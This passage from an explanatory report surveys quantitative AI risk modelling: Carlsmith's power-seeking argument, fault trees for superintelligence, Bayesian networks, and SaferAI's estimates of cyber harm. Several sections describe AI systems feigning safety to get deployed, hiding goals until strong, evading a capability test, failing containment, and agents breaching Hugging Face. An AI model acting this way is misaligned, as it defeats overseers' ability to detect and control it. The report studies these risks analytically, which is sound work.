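| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than about $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% | 7.3% |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 8.1% |
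| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

**Premises 1 and 2.** The 65% comes from Carlsmith's own forecast of AI progress, and he encourages readers with different forecasts to use their own number. His main doubt about the incentives is that planning and strategic awareness may be less useful than they seem. Companies might do the same work with collections of specialised systems that don't together form an APS system.

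Carlsmith finds Premise 3 hard to judge. Machine learning selects systems that behave well on some measurable test, and developers don't directly control or understand the objectives those systems end up with. He therefore expects it to be very difficult to build a system that would never seek power under any circumstances. But a system only has to behave well in the circumstances it meets, and training that penalises visible power-seeking might do much to ensure that. The dangerous system also has to look good enough to deploy. It might manage this by pretending to be safer than it is, but only a system with a particular pattern of incentives would do so, and the pretence would have to escape detection. Competition and overconfidence could also lead people to deploy a system they had reason to doubt.

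**Premise 4.** If the first three premises are true, someone is probably building systems that would misbehave and that others are tempted to use, so Carlsmith thinks serious failures are much more likely. He gives a 35% chance that they cause less than $1 trillion in damage, mainly because smaller accidents would probably come first and serve as warnings, and because companies and governments have strong reasons to avoid such large mistakes. But he is pessimistic about international coordination and expects the least careful developers to put pressure on the rest.

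**Premises 5 and 6.** A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but still very far from the disempowerment of everyone. Carlsmith thinks the world might regain control at that point, though things would look dire. He says he has thought little about premise 6. Someone who expected the AI systems to create a good future without human control would give it a much lower probability.

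The final column breaks down the 95% chance of avoiding this catastrophe. The largest part, 35 percentage points, is the chance that nobody can affordably build APS systems by 2070. Someone certain that they can be built would replace the 65% with 100%, which raises the product from 5.1% to 7.9% without changing any assumption about how the systems would behave.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which step he had reconsidered. Doubling premise 3 to 80% would bring the total above 10%, and so would modest increases in several premises. For example, raising each of the first five by a fifth, so that 65% became 78% and 40% became 48%, would give 12.8%.

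Small disagreements multiply in this way, so the method gives a wide range of answers. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for every premise, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He asks readers not to put too much weight on the numbers, but he prefers them to phrases like "significant risk" because they make it easier to see where people disagree. For example, two people who both say 5% may disagree about every premise.

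Other researchers can also examine each step of the argument separately. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises to related claims, including that some AI systems will be aware of whether they are in training or deployment, and that some capable, misaligned systems will seek power to achieve their goals. Evidence from existing systems can bear on claims like these long before anyone can observe the final outcome. But the review's claims differ somewhat from Carlsmith's premises, so his probabilities don't apply to them directly.

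### Do long chains make risks look small?

Each added step with a probability below 1 lowers the final estimate, so some critics suspect that a long chain can produce a low estimate that the evidence doesn't support. Carlsmith discusses this criticism, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the "multiple-stage fallacy".

Breaking a risk into steps can make the estimate too low if analysts are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. If an analyst never goes above 90%, the combined probability of six steps can't exceed about 53%, and that of 20 steps can't exceed about 12%, however good the evidence is. The analyst could make any danger look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps.

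The other mechanism is a failure to learn from the earlier steps. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless about AI, and that three things have to go wrong for a catastrophe to happen. Each has a 20% chance in a careful world and a 60% chance in a careless one. Considered alone, each has a 40% chance, and 40% multiplied by itself three times is 6.4%. But once one thing has gone wrong, the world is probably careless, and the chance of the next rises to 50%. After two failures, the chance of the third is 56%. The correct answer is

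0.40 × 0.50 × 0.56 = 0.112, or 11.2%

This is nearly double the naive figure. To get it right, the analyst has to imagine a world where the earlier failures have already happened, which is difficult when that world is very different from the present one.

Carlsmith tries to estimate each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, which is why his estimate for premise 4, for example, is as high as it is. He also rewrote the argument with three premises to check whether the number of steps affected the result. He gave 65% to APS systems becoming possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones then causing an existential catastrophe. The product is 4.6%, compared with 5.1% for the longer version. He then restated both versions in terms of avoiding catastrophe, and again got about a 95% chance of avoiding it.

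These checks show that his numbers are consistent with one another. They don't show much more, as he concedes, because by then he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would give the long version to one group of people and the short version to another, and compare the overall probabilities.

He also replies that short arguments have their own bias. Someone who estimates the chance of catastrophe directly may forget how many separate things it requires, and some outcomes do require many. Showing that one method is biased doesn't show that another is better. The bias in multi-step estimates can also work in the opposite direction. If an analyst lists ten things that must all go right for humanity to survive, the same reluctance to put any step above 90% gives at most a 35% chance of survival. The charge is a good reason to distrust a low total whose steps were estimated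 separately, and to try dividing the same risk in several ways, but not to assume that the true risk is high.

### Routes outside the chain

A conclusion can be true even when one of the premises is false. Carlsmith accepts this criticism and gives examples. Someone might build APS systems out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives. People might deploy a dangerous system by accident, even though deploying it didn't look attractive. A system that lacked one of the three APS properties might still seek power. If his six probabilities are sound, their product is therefore a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI before 2070.

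Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and calls the adjustment "especially unprincipled". He defends the chain on the grounds that it contains the things he is most uncertain about. If he learned that one of the premises was false, he would be far less worried, at least for the next half-century. This defence is reasonable as long as the missing routes are minor variations on the main one. But he deliberately leaves out other kinds of catastrophe, such as AI that gives the wrong people too much power. If those had a 3% chance and were independent, combining them with his 5% through an OR gate would give a total of about 8%. It is therefore a mistake to quote his 5% as the total existential risk from AI, which he didn't estimate.

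He also has two reasons to doubt the argument as a whole. It feels to him like one very specific story about the future, and he suspects that such stories are usually wrong. Most of the people he discusses the subject with are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to allow for both when he chose his numbers, but he had no method for doing so.

### A tree with more than one route

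A fault tree can hold alternative routes as well as steps that must all happen. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew one for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people build a "seed" AI that improves itself, or builds better successors, until the result is superintelligent. It then gains enough power to dominate the world and uses that power to cause a global catastrophe. Six conditions must all hold:

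1. Superintelligence is possible by this route.
2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the AI gains its decisive advantage.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on its unsafe goals.

The tree branches below these conditions. A seed AI might have a new design or be a copy of a human brain. Either is enough, so the two options belong under an OR gate. Copying a brain requires people to scan it, translate the scan into a digital form and run the result, so those three steps belong under an AND gate. Barrett and Baum also include branches marked "other" for possibilities that nobody has described, much as Kaplan and Garrick recommended.

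The choice between an "or" gate and an "and" gate can matter more than the choice of numbers. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the finished superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they write that the AI gains its advantage if it becomes superintelligent *and* nobody contains it. If the two failures are independent and have chances of 50% and 20%, the "or" version gives 60% and the "and" version gives 10%.

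Elsewhere Barrett and Baum mark such doubts with gates labelled "AND/OR?". They list four kinds of safety measure that designers could build into a seed AI, including stable goals and openness to further training. If any one of these is enough to keep the AI's goals safe, the built-in protection fails only if all four fail. With an independent 50% chance of failure for each, the probability of that is about 6%. If the AI needs all four, the protection fails if any one fails, and the probability rises to about 94%. Barrett and Baum suggest giving each version of the tree a probability. Equal weights would give 50%, which is far from the answer under either assumption, so an analyst should report the two results as well as their average.

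Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of their tree because so many were highly uncertain. A year later, in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) added some illustrative ones to see how much a disagreement between two writers on superintelligence, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, would affect the result. Bostrom argues that an AI could hide its real goals until it was strong enough to act on them. Goertzel thinks a moderately intelligent AI would reveal its goals before then, because keeping up a deception is hard. They also disagree about how hard it is to give an AI good values and whether an AI might develop them by itself.

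| Condition | Value based on Bostrom's arguments | Value based on Goertzel's arguments | Weights (Bostrom, Goertzel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Containment fails | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9 |
| 4. Humans fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 5. The AI does not make its own goals safe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.9, 0.1 |

Baum and his co-authors chose all these values, including the weights, which express how convincing they found each side. They set the other three conditions to 1 for convenience. Bostrom's column gives a 51% chance of catastrophe and Goertzel's gives 10%. Combining the columns with the weights gives about 25%.

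Baum and colleagues warn that this is probably too high, perhaps by several orders of magnitude. Setting the other conditions to 1 assumes, among other things, that somebody will certainly build a seed AI, and they think the probability is much lower. They also put little effort into the estimates, and both Bostrom and Goertzel could be wrong.

The exercise is more useful for comparing decisions. One proposal is to confine an AI so that it can't exchange information with the outside world. Confinement should make condition 3 less likely, but it may make condition 4 more likely, because an isolated AI has fewer chances to learn what people value. In the weighted version, conditions 3 and 4 have probabilities of 0.51 and 0.55. If strict confinement changed them to 0.40 and 0.75, the total risk would rise from about 25% to about 27%, although an assessment of containment alone would show an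 improvement.

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that traditional fault trees suit AI. An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, look up how often each fails, and combine the results. Nobody can divide a neural network this way, and its behaviour may change when its developer retrains it. It can also fail in ways missing from the fault tree, for example by meeting its objective in a way its designers never considered. Wisakanto and colleagues compare AI to a control system whose logic could rewrite itself while running.

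Barrett and Baum argue that established methods still apply, because a catastrophe caused by superintelligence would involve events, conditions and human decisions, like other technological disasters. Their position is closer than it appears to that of Wisakanto and colleagues, who object mainly to deriving an AI system's failures from its components. Most of Barrett and Baum's tree instead concerns what people do and what happens around the system. A tree can include the event "the tests miss the problem" without explaining what is happening inside the network. But the probability of that event can't come from a catalogue of failure rates, so someone has to estimate it using their own judgment.

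### From trees to networks

In a simple fault tree, each event contributes to the one above it, but many arguments about AI involve factors that each affect several others. Whether AI progress is sudden or gradual, for instance, affects how much warning people get, how well safety research keeps up, and whether one developer gets far ahead of the others.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map such connections. Davidmanheim (2021) introduced it in *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)* as an effort to show how the main hypotheses and disagreements in the debate depend on one another, and to turn the map into software that accepts probabilities. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), builds on an earlier diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah and draws on a literature review and discussions with experts. The model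 begins with analogies and general beliefs about AI, then covers the possible routes to high-level machine intelligence, how quickly its abilities might grow, and whether training could produce systems that pursue goals of their own. Later parts cover the effects of safety research and the ways humans could lose control.

A map like this lets someone change one belief and follow the consequences. It can also combine different kinds of reasoning. According to *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, a chapter about a later project to automate such models, an MTAIR software demonstration included Carlsmith's argument as its "inside view", an estimate from the details of the case, and weighed it against "outside views", estimates from more general considerations. Such a model can account separately for doubts like Carlsmith's suspicion that very specific stories about the future usually turn out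 wrong, though someone still has to choose the weights.

### How a Bayesian network learns from evidence

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depends on its direct causes. The chance of any complete combination of values is the product of one entry from each table:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | direct causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | direct causes of xₙ)

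Carlsmith's chain is a special case of a network, with only one path through it. A fault tree is another special case, in which the events below a gate fully determine its outcome. In a network more generally, events can make an outcome more or less likely without determining it.

Consider an invented example. There is a 20% chance that a new AI system has a dangerous skill at hacking, and separately a 30% chance that a capable group is planning an attack this year. The chance of a serious successful attack depends on both:

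| Does the system have the skill? | Is a capable group planning an attack? | Chance of a serious attack this year |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1% |
| No | Yes | 4% |
| Yes | No | 3% |
| Yes | Yes | 20% |

Weighting the rows by how likely they are gives an overall chance of 3.1%. Now suppose the developer has a test that 90% of systems with the skill would trigger, along with 10% of systems without it. If this system triggers the test, the chance that it has the skill becomes

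(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 0.69, or 69%

Carrying this change through the network doubles the chance of an attack to 6.2%. If the system doesn't trigger the test, the chance of the skill falls to 2.7% and the chance of an attack to 2.1%. Some risk remains because people can attack without the system's help.

Evidence about a later step also changes the probability of an earlier one. If a serious attack happens before anyone has run the test, the chance that the system has the skill rises from 20% to 52%. Barrett and Baum (2017) point out in *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process* that if time passes without the signs a hypothesis predicts, an analyst should count that as evidence too. They recommend including intermediate steps that people can check, so that a forecast doesn't depend entirely on experts whose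 judgments nobody can test until the end.

Networks can also distinguish between observing something and causing it. In the example, a system that doesn't trigger the test is probably safe. But suppose the developer had trained the system to avoid triggering the test without removing the skill. The test result would then carry no information about the skill, so the chance that the system has it would still be 20%, and the risk of an attack would still be 3.1%. Judea Pearl, the computer scientist who formalised Bayesian networks, also developed rules for calculating the effects of interventions like this one.

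Jackson and colleagues compare two leading proposals for modelling AI risk. One estimates selected scenarios, and the other uses a Bayesian network to set risk thresholds. They see two main advantages in networks. First, the diagram shows how variables depend on each other. In a cyberattack, for example, later stages can't begin until the earlier ones succeed. Some simpler models from cybersecurity treat the variables as independent or only weakly related. Second, the same network can use evidence from capability tests, from experts who deliberately attack a system to find its weaknesses, and from real incidents.

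To connect a network to a threshold, an analyst can set the highest acceptable chance of harm and look for findings that would raise the estimate above it. If the limit in the example were 5% a year, a positive test would put the system over it and a negative one would not. This result depends heavily on the bottom row of the table. If the figure there were 10% instead of 20%, a positive test would give only about 4.1%, and the same system would pass.

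### Why the tables grow so quickly

The attack in the example has two direct causes, each with two possible values, so its table has four rows. Every additional yes-or-no cause doubles the number of rows:

| Direct causes | Rows in the table |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 |

If each cause can be low, medium or high, ten causes require 59,049 rows. No expert can give a considered probability for each, and most of the combinations have never occurred. Jackson and colleagues say these networks are limited by the difficulty of getting well-calibrated numbers from experts and by the computing needed to draw conclusions from large networks.

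A well-designed network keeps the number of probabilities manageable by giving each variable few direct causes. Twenty yes-or-no variables with no structure would need more than a million probabilities, but they need at most 160 if none has more than three direct causes. An analyst can also add intermediate variables. For example, ten causes of an attack might divide into five that affect the attackers' ability and five that affect the strength of the defences. Two tables of 32 rows and one of four rows then replace a single table of 1,024 rows.

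This saving depends on the assumption that the five causes in each group affect the attack only through attackers' ability or the strength of defences. If a new AI system helps attackers and also leads companies to dismiss their security staff, it belongs in both groups, and a network that places it in only one will give the wrong answer however carefully experts fill in the tables. New evidence can correct the probabilities in a network, but ordinary updating doesn't add a missing arrow or a variable that nobody thought of.

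### Why a network cannot contain a loop

The arrows in a Bayesian network can never lead back to where they started. Suppose one company's haste makes a rival hurry, which makes the first company hurry more. To work out the probability that either company hurries, an analyst would first need to know whether the other does, so the rule of multiplying one entry from each table can't be applied.

Some feedback matters a great deal for AI risk. Carlsmith, for example, expects competition to draw cautious developers into taking risks and early accidents to make people more careful. In his chain, he has to combine both effects in a single probability for premise 4, so a reader can't see how strong he thinks each one is.

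An analyst can remove the loop by dating the steps, as in a pathway, but must then make a separate copy of each variable for every period. Twenty variables tracked yearly for ten years become 200. A yes-or-no variable with three direct causes also needs a probability table with 16 rows instead of eight if it depends on its own value in the previous year. The analyst must either estimate new tables for each year or assume that the same ones apply every year, although the arrival of much more capable AI is the kind of event that would change them.

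## Can measured AI capabilities be converted into expected harm?

Developers publish test scores for new frontier systems, and most of their safety policies rely on them. For example, if a system reaches a certain level of hacking skill, the developer adds safeguards. But a capability score is only one input to a risk estimate, and a higher score doesn't always mean more harm. A rise from 60% to 80% on a hacking test might not increase harm at all, because the extra problems require skills criminals don't need, or it might remove the last obstacle to a new kind of crime. A developer that measures only skill also can't tell how much its safeguards reduce harm.

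SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, has developed a six-step method for converting capability scores into expected harm. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The method is meant to support claims such as "if a system scores above this level, we can be 90% confident that the expected yearly damage will exceed $1 billion".

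### Choosing scenarios and breaking them down

The first step is to choose scenarios. An analyst lists the possible attackers, targets and types of attack (called vectors), preferably using existing classifications. For cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues use the research organisation RAND's five levels of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable state agencies. Combining these with lists of targets and vectors can produce 560 possibilities.

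Most of these aren't worth modelling. The team removed implausible combinations, near-duplicates and attacks in which AI would hardly help, and favoured kinds of attack that have been common. With advice from four cybersecurity experts, they ended up with nine scenarios.

Favouring common attacks makes the estimates easier but leaves out new dangers, such as experts' suggestion that an AI agent might itself become the attacker. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this bias but argue that new kinds of attack are probably a small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Multiplying a baseline by uplift also fails for attacks that nobody carries out today, because their baseline is zero and the result is therefore always zero. An analyst would have to estimate the future number of these attacks from scratch.

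In the second step, the analyst breaks each scenario into four factors:

expected yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per successful attack

AI could change each factor separately. It might let more people attempt an attack, let each of them try more often, make each attempt more likely to succeed, or help attackers do more damage. An attack has several steps, taken from MITRE's catalogue of attackers' techniques, and it fails if any step fails, so its chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each step.

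Dividing an attack into narrow steps can often make it easier for an expert to judge, and shows where a defence would help most. But a detailed model includes only the routes someone has listed, while an expert who estimates the whole attack can allow for others. Experts may also imagine different methods when they estimate separate steps, so that the combined figure describes no attack that could happen. Murray and colleagues keep dividing a step until an expert can estimate it, and stop when further division would introduce more error than it removes.

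### Estimating the baseline

The third step is to estimate all four factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. The team used reports from security companies, government agencies and the police, and had an expert review each model. In one scenario, criminals use ransomware against small firms, stealing and locking their data and demanding payment. The team estimated that 10 groups of the relevant kind each make 200 attempts a year, that 6.4% of attempts succeed, and that each successful attack costs the victim about $0.8 million. Multiplying these gives losses of about $102 million a year.

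They then compared this estimate with outside data. Their figures imply that the 10 groups, with about 100 members in all, collect roughly $20 million a year in ransoms. If the other criminals in the business earn about the same per person, the worldwide total is about $600 million. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million. This supports the rough size of the estimate but not the separate figures behind it. Half as many attempts with twice the chance of success would give the same total, but would have different implications for what AI could change.

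In another check, the team secretly replaced three of the 12 probabilities in a model, and the reasons given for them, with false ones and sent the model to an expert reviewer. He objected to all three. This is good evidence that he was paying attention, but the check involved only one reviewer and one subject with plenty of data from past attacks. A reviewer would find it harder to spot a false probability for something that has never happened.

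### Benchmarks as risk indicators

The fourth step is to choose what Murray and colleagues call key risk indicators, which are measurements that can show how much AI changes each factor. One option is an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports one. Uplift studies come closer than most tests to measuring AI's effect on a factor, but they are expensive, their results soon go out of date, and they can't be run on systems that don't exist yet. Some would also be impractical, such as an experiment that required a state's best hackers to spy on a defence contractor.

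SaferAI therefore uses benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks that anyone can run cheaply on many AI systems. The team considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and rejected most of them, often because they consisted of multiple-choice questions or relied on another AI system for grading. It chose Cybench, which contains 40 hacking puzzles from competitions, and BountyBench, which contains real software flaws for which companies paid rewards.

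These benchmarks fit some factors much better than others. Finding a flaw in real software is clearly relevant to breaking into a company, but neither benchmark tests how well an AI can deceive people, which is central to phishing. The team used Cybench to estimate the size of ransom payments because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but acknowledged that payments may have little to do with either benchmark.

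A benchmark also stops being useful once it is saturated, meaning the best systems solve nearly all of it. The team chose benchmarks that were not yet saturated, but scores were already rising quickly. In May 2024, GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's tasks. By October 2025, the best scores the team used were 55% on Cybench, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 12.5% on BountyBench. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so these scores don't describe the best systems of late 2026.

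Once a system can solve the hardest task, the method gives the same result no matter how much more capable the system is. Distinguishing between such systems requires harder tasks and new expert estimates. A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI's summary of the project, makes a similar point about Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic introduced in 2026. The commenter thinks its benchmark scores reveal little about its potential impact.

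### From scores to probabilities

In the fifth step, experts connect the benchmark to the factors in the model. A typical question is, "If this is the hardest task an AI can solve, and a criminal group has full access to that AI, what is the chance that the group completes this step of the attack?" "Can solve" means that the AI succeeds more than nine times out of ten. The experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, which gives a rough curve from score to probability. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) piloted this approach using Cybench.

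SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons in a meeting led by superforecasters, people with unusually accurate forecasting records, and answered again. Each expert gave 50 sets of answers per round, covering ten factors at five levels of difficulty. The exercise cost about $10,000, took eight weeks and covered only one scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight scenarios, the team used five simulated experts, created by giving Claude Sonnet 4.5 different professional profiles, whose reliability has to be assessed separately.

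The experts had to imagine an AI that solves every task up to a certain difficulty and mostly fails at anything harder. Real systems may solve a hard task while failing an easier one. To place a real system on the scale, the team ranks the tasks by difficulty, adds up the ranks of those the system solved, and finds the level at which the imagined AI would have about the same total. Two systems with different strengths can therefore receive the same level.

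The sixth step combines the estimates in a Bayesian network. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws values from the experts' ranges and multiplies them to produce a range of possible yearly damage.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a certain kind of fraud costs companies $20 million a year, and experts think that a new AI system would change each factor as follows:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
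|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 20 | 25 | 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 50 | 80 | 1.6 |
| Chance of success | 4% | 5% | 1.25 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 | 1.2 |
| Expected yearly damage | $20 million | $60 million | 3 |

None of the factors even doubles, but together they triple the damage. The uplift is $40 million a year.

The estimate depends on assumptions about companies' defences and AI developers' safeguards. If companies responded to the new attacks with better defences and cut the chance of success to 2%, the total would be $24 million and the uplift $4 million. SaferAI's models hold defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders do. They also assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, because people have repeatedly found ways around developers' safeguards. If either assumption is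 wrong, the models will tend to overstate the harm.

### Results of the cyber study

The table gives the direction of the estimated change in each of the nine scenarios when attackers use the best AI of late 2025.

| Attacker | Attack | Change in expected yearly damage |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing and invoice fraud | Increase, the largest of the nine |
| Very small criminal group | Data theft and extortion | Increase |
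| Very small criminal group | Stealing and selling access to companies | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Overloading a company's online services | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against small firms | Increase |
| Crime syndicate | Ransomware against large firms | Decrease |
| State-level institution | Disruption of smaller infrastructure | Increase |
| State-level institution | Disruption of larger infrastructure | Increase |
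| Top state agency | Espionage | Decrease |

Murray and colleagues found no clear tendency for AI to help weak attackers more than strong ones, or the reverse. None of the four factors was the main cause of the increases across the scenarios. The estimated risk was also higher for an imagined AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks than for the AI of late 2025.

The two decreases are partly a side effect of the method. The simulated experts thought current AI might hinder skilled attackers, but they also tended to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. Suppose an attack usually causes $1 million in damage but has a 5% chance of causing $21 million, for an average of $2 million. If an estimator thinks AI will raise the usual damage to $1.2 million but leaves out the rare expensive case, the average appears to fall by 40%. The decreases are therefore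 weak evidence that AI makes these attacks less harmful, and the same problem could hide part of the increase in other scenarios.

The dollar totals are also easy to misread. For ransomware against small firms, the simulated experts' most likely total was about $103 million a year with late-2025 AI, and $196 million with an AI that could solve every task. These figures aren't directly comparable with the baseline of $102 million, because the baseline is a simple product of best guesses, while they are the peaks of wide, lopsided distributions with higher averages. The similarity between the baseline and the first figure therefore doesn't show that late-2025 AI made no difference. With late-2025 AI, the 5th and 95th percentiles were about $9 million and $1.75 billion. The human experts expected much larger increases than the simulated ones, sometimes more than ten times as large.

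Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but think the results can help show which risks to prioritize. Even this use requires care, because an error that affects some scenarios more than others will distort their ranking. The nine totals don't add up to the total risk from AI-assisted cybercrime, because the team often had to narrow a scenario so they could estimate it.

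### Would it be better to ask about the damage directly?

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argues that experts could estimate harm more accurately without the detailed model. The experts would consider everything known about a new AI system, not only its benchmark scores, and say how much damage they expect. The commenter also argues that multiplying separate factors misses how they affect one another. For example, if an attack becomes very profitable, many more criminals may take it up.

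Murray and colleagues concede that their models don't include this connection between the chance of success and the number of attackers. In the invented example, if the higher chance of success attracted 50 groups instead of 25, the expected damage would be $120 million instead of $60 million. An expert who considers each factor alone could easily miss this increase, although the model could include the connection if the experts had time to estimate it.

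A model does show where people disagree, which is the advantage Carlsmith claimed for his premises. Two experts may find that they agree about the chance of success but not about the number of attackers, and can then look for evidence about the number. The commenter accepts that explicit models make estimates easier to check, but an estimate that is easy to check can still be wrong, and SaferAI has not yet tested its results against real incident data. It could have one group of experts use the model and ask another group for direct estimates, then compare both sets of answers with later losses.

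### A larger and rarer attack

The nine scenarios mostly concern familiar crimes with limited losses. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers a threat closer to a catastrophe. A worm is a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, so a single attack can do damage around the world. GovAI used historical cases, a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters, and a model that separates the attackers' ability, their willingness and the resulting damage.

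The survey's respondents also estimated what would happen if AI made the ability to carry out such attacks widely available. Under that assumption, their median probability of a worm attack in 2026 that does at least $10 billion in damage about tripled. Their median estimate of expected yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These figures assume that AI provides the ability, so a forecast would also need the probability that it does, which capability tests could help to estimate. Past worms offer much less evidence than past ransomware, so the worm estimate depends more on judgement. GovAI treats its results as a preliminary argument that companies should test for the ability.

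### Biology and the limits of a null result

Murray and colleagues also intend their method to apply to biological weapons, and they describe a related calculation by Righetti. Righetti starts from a hypothetical study in which AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points, then estimates how much this would increase the chance of a lone terrorist starting an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's study of AI-enabled epidemics instead examines people's forecasts of the epidemic itself.

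A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, tested whether AI models from mid-2025 helped 153 novices do laboratory work, which is a much earlier step in the chain. On the main measure of success, 4 of the 77 novices with AI succeeded (5.2%), against 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%).

The trial had too few successes to distinguish no effect from a fairly large one. A standard 95% confidence interval for AI's effect on the success rate runs from a fall of about 10 percentage points to a rise of about 7, so AI might have doubled the novices' chance of success, from 6.6% to about 13%, without the trial detecting it. A 10-point rise like the one Righetti imagined looks unlikely for these people and models, though he had in mind a different group, undergraduates, doing a different task.

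Later models may give better help, and people with laboratory training, who have the best chance of succeeding, may benefit in ways that novices can't. Laboratory work is also only one part of an attack, and the trial didn't measure how many people would attempt one or how much harm it would do.

The trial's result and a forecast of increased epidemic risk could therefore both be correct. A forecaster who expected AI to turn large numbers of untrained people into capable attackers should lower their risk estimate, at least for mid-2025 models. One who worried mainly about trained biologists using later models has much less reason to change theirs. Forecasters can learn from a trial like this only if they said beforehand which people and which steps they expected AI to affect.

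History provides a rough check on the baseline. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk. Suppose there had been no attack of a certain kind in 50 years. If the true chance were 6% a year, the probability of that would be only about 5%, so the true chance is probably lower. But we can't tell from the record whether it is 1% or 0.01%, and the record is even weaker evidence about a future in which AI has changed what attackers can do.

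### What incident data can show

Real attacks should provide the best test of these models, but the records are poor. Criminals mostly reveal their successes, many victims keep quiet to protect their reputations, and some attacks go unnoticed. Analysts need to know about failed attacks as well as successful ones to estimate the chance of success. The available figures also conflict. According to the companies Chainalysis and Coveware, about 30% of ransomware victims pay. A survey by the security company Sophos found that at least 56% did, but its figure may be higher because it asked victims about their worst attack.

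It is also hard to tell what part AI played. A convincing phishing email might come from an AI or from a fluent writer, and a criminal who used AI might have succeeded without it. Murray and colleagues describe a study by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents involving AI. The study identified the steps that take up at least a tenth of an attacker's resources and measured how much AI reduces the resources those steps require. This method can show where AI helps attackers most, but not how many of the attacks would have failed or never started without it.

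The baseline without AI is also becoming harder to measure. SaferAI relied mostly on data from the years before criminals widely used AI. These data get older every year, while new data increasingly include attacks in which AI played a part. Suppose yearly losses from ransomware double between 2024 and 2028. To attribute the increase to AI, an analyst must know what losses would have been in 2028 without AI, which nobody can observe. The old baseline is a poor substitute because cybercrime changes quickly for other reasons. In Sophos's surveys, for example, the average ransom payment fell from $2 million to $1 million in one year.

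GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* estimates worldwide losses to provide a baseline for judging AI's effect. It also raises the question of how large an increase should trigger action, with 10% as one possibility. A 10% effect would be almost impossible to detect among changes as large as those in ransom payments. But as Murray and colleagues point out, if a model predicted ten times as much damage and losses hardly changed, that would be strong evidence against the model. Incident data can therefore rule out some extreme predictions without confirming the moderate ones.

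### Near misses

For events that have never happened, analysts can look at incidents that might have become much worse. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The breach is direct evidence that AI agents can get through a real company's defences without a human choosing the target. Analysts who gave this step a very low probability in their models should raise that estimate.

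Estimating the probability of a catastrophe also requires knowing how many such breaches happen each year and how likely each one is to become a catastrophe. If there were four a year, and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of turning into an attack that does $10 billion in damage, the chance of such an attack would be about 0.4% a year. Better reporting could improve the estimate of the first number. The second is much harder to estimate, because no breach of this kind has gone that far, and the chance depends on what the agents would have done next and how quickly people would have stopped them. It would also change as AI systems improved.

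An analyst can't estimate a rate from a single near miss either, without knowing how many similar tests took place without a breach and how many breaches nobody noticed or disclosed. If companies start looking harder, the number of reported near misses may rise even while the danger falls.

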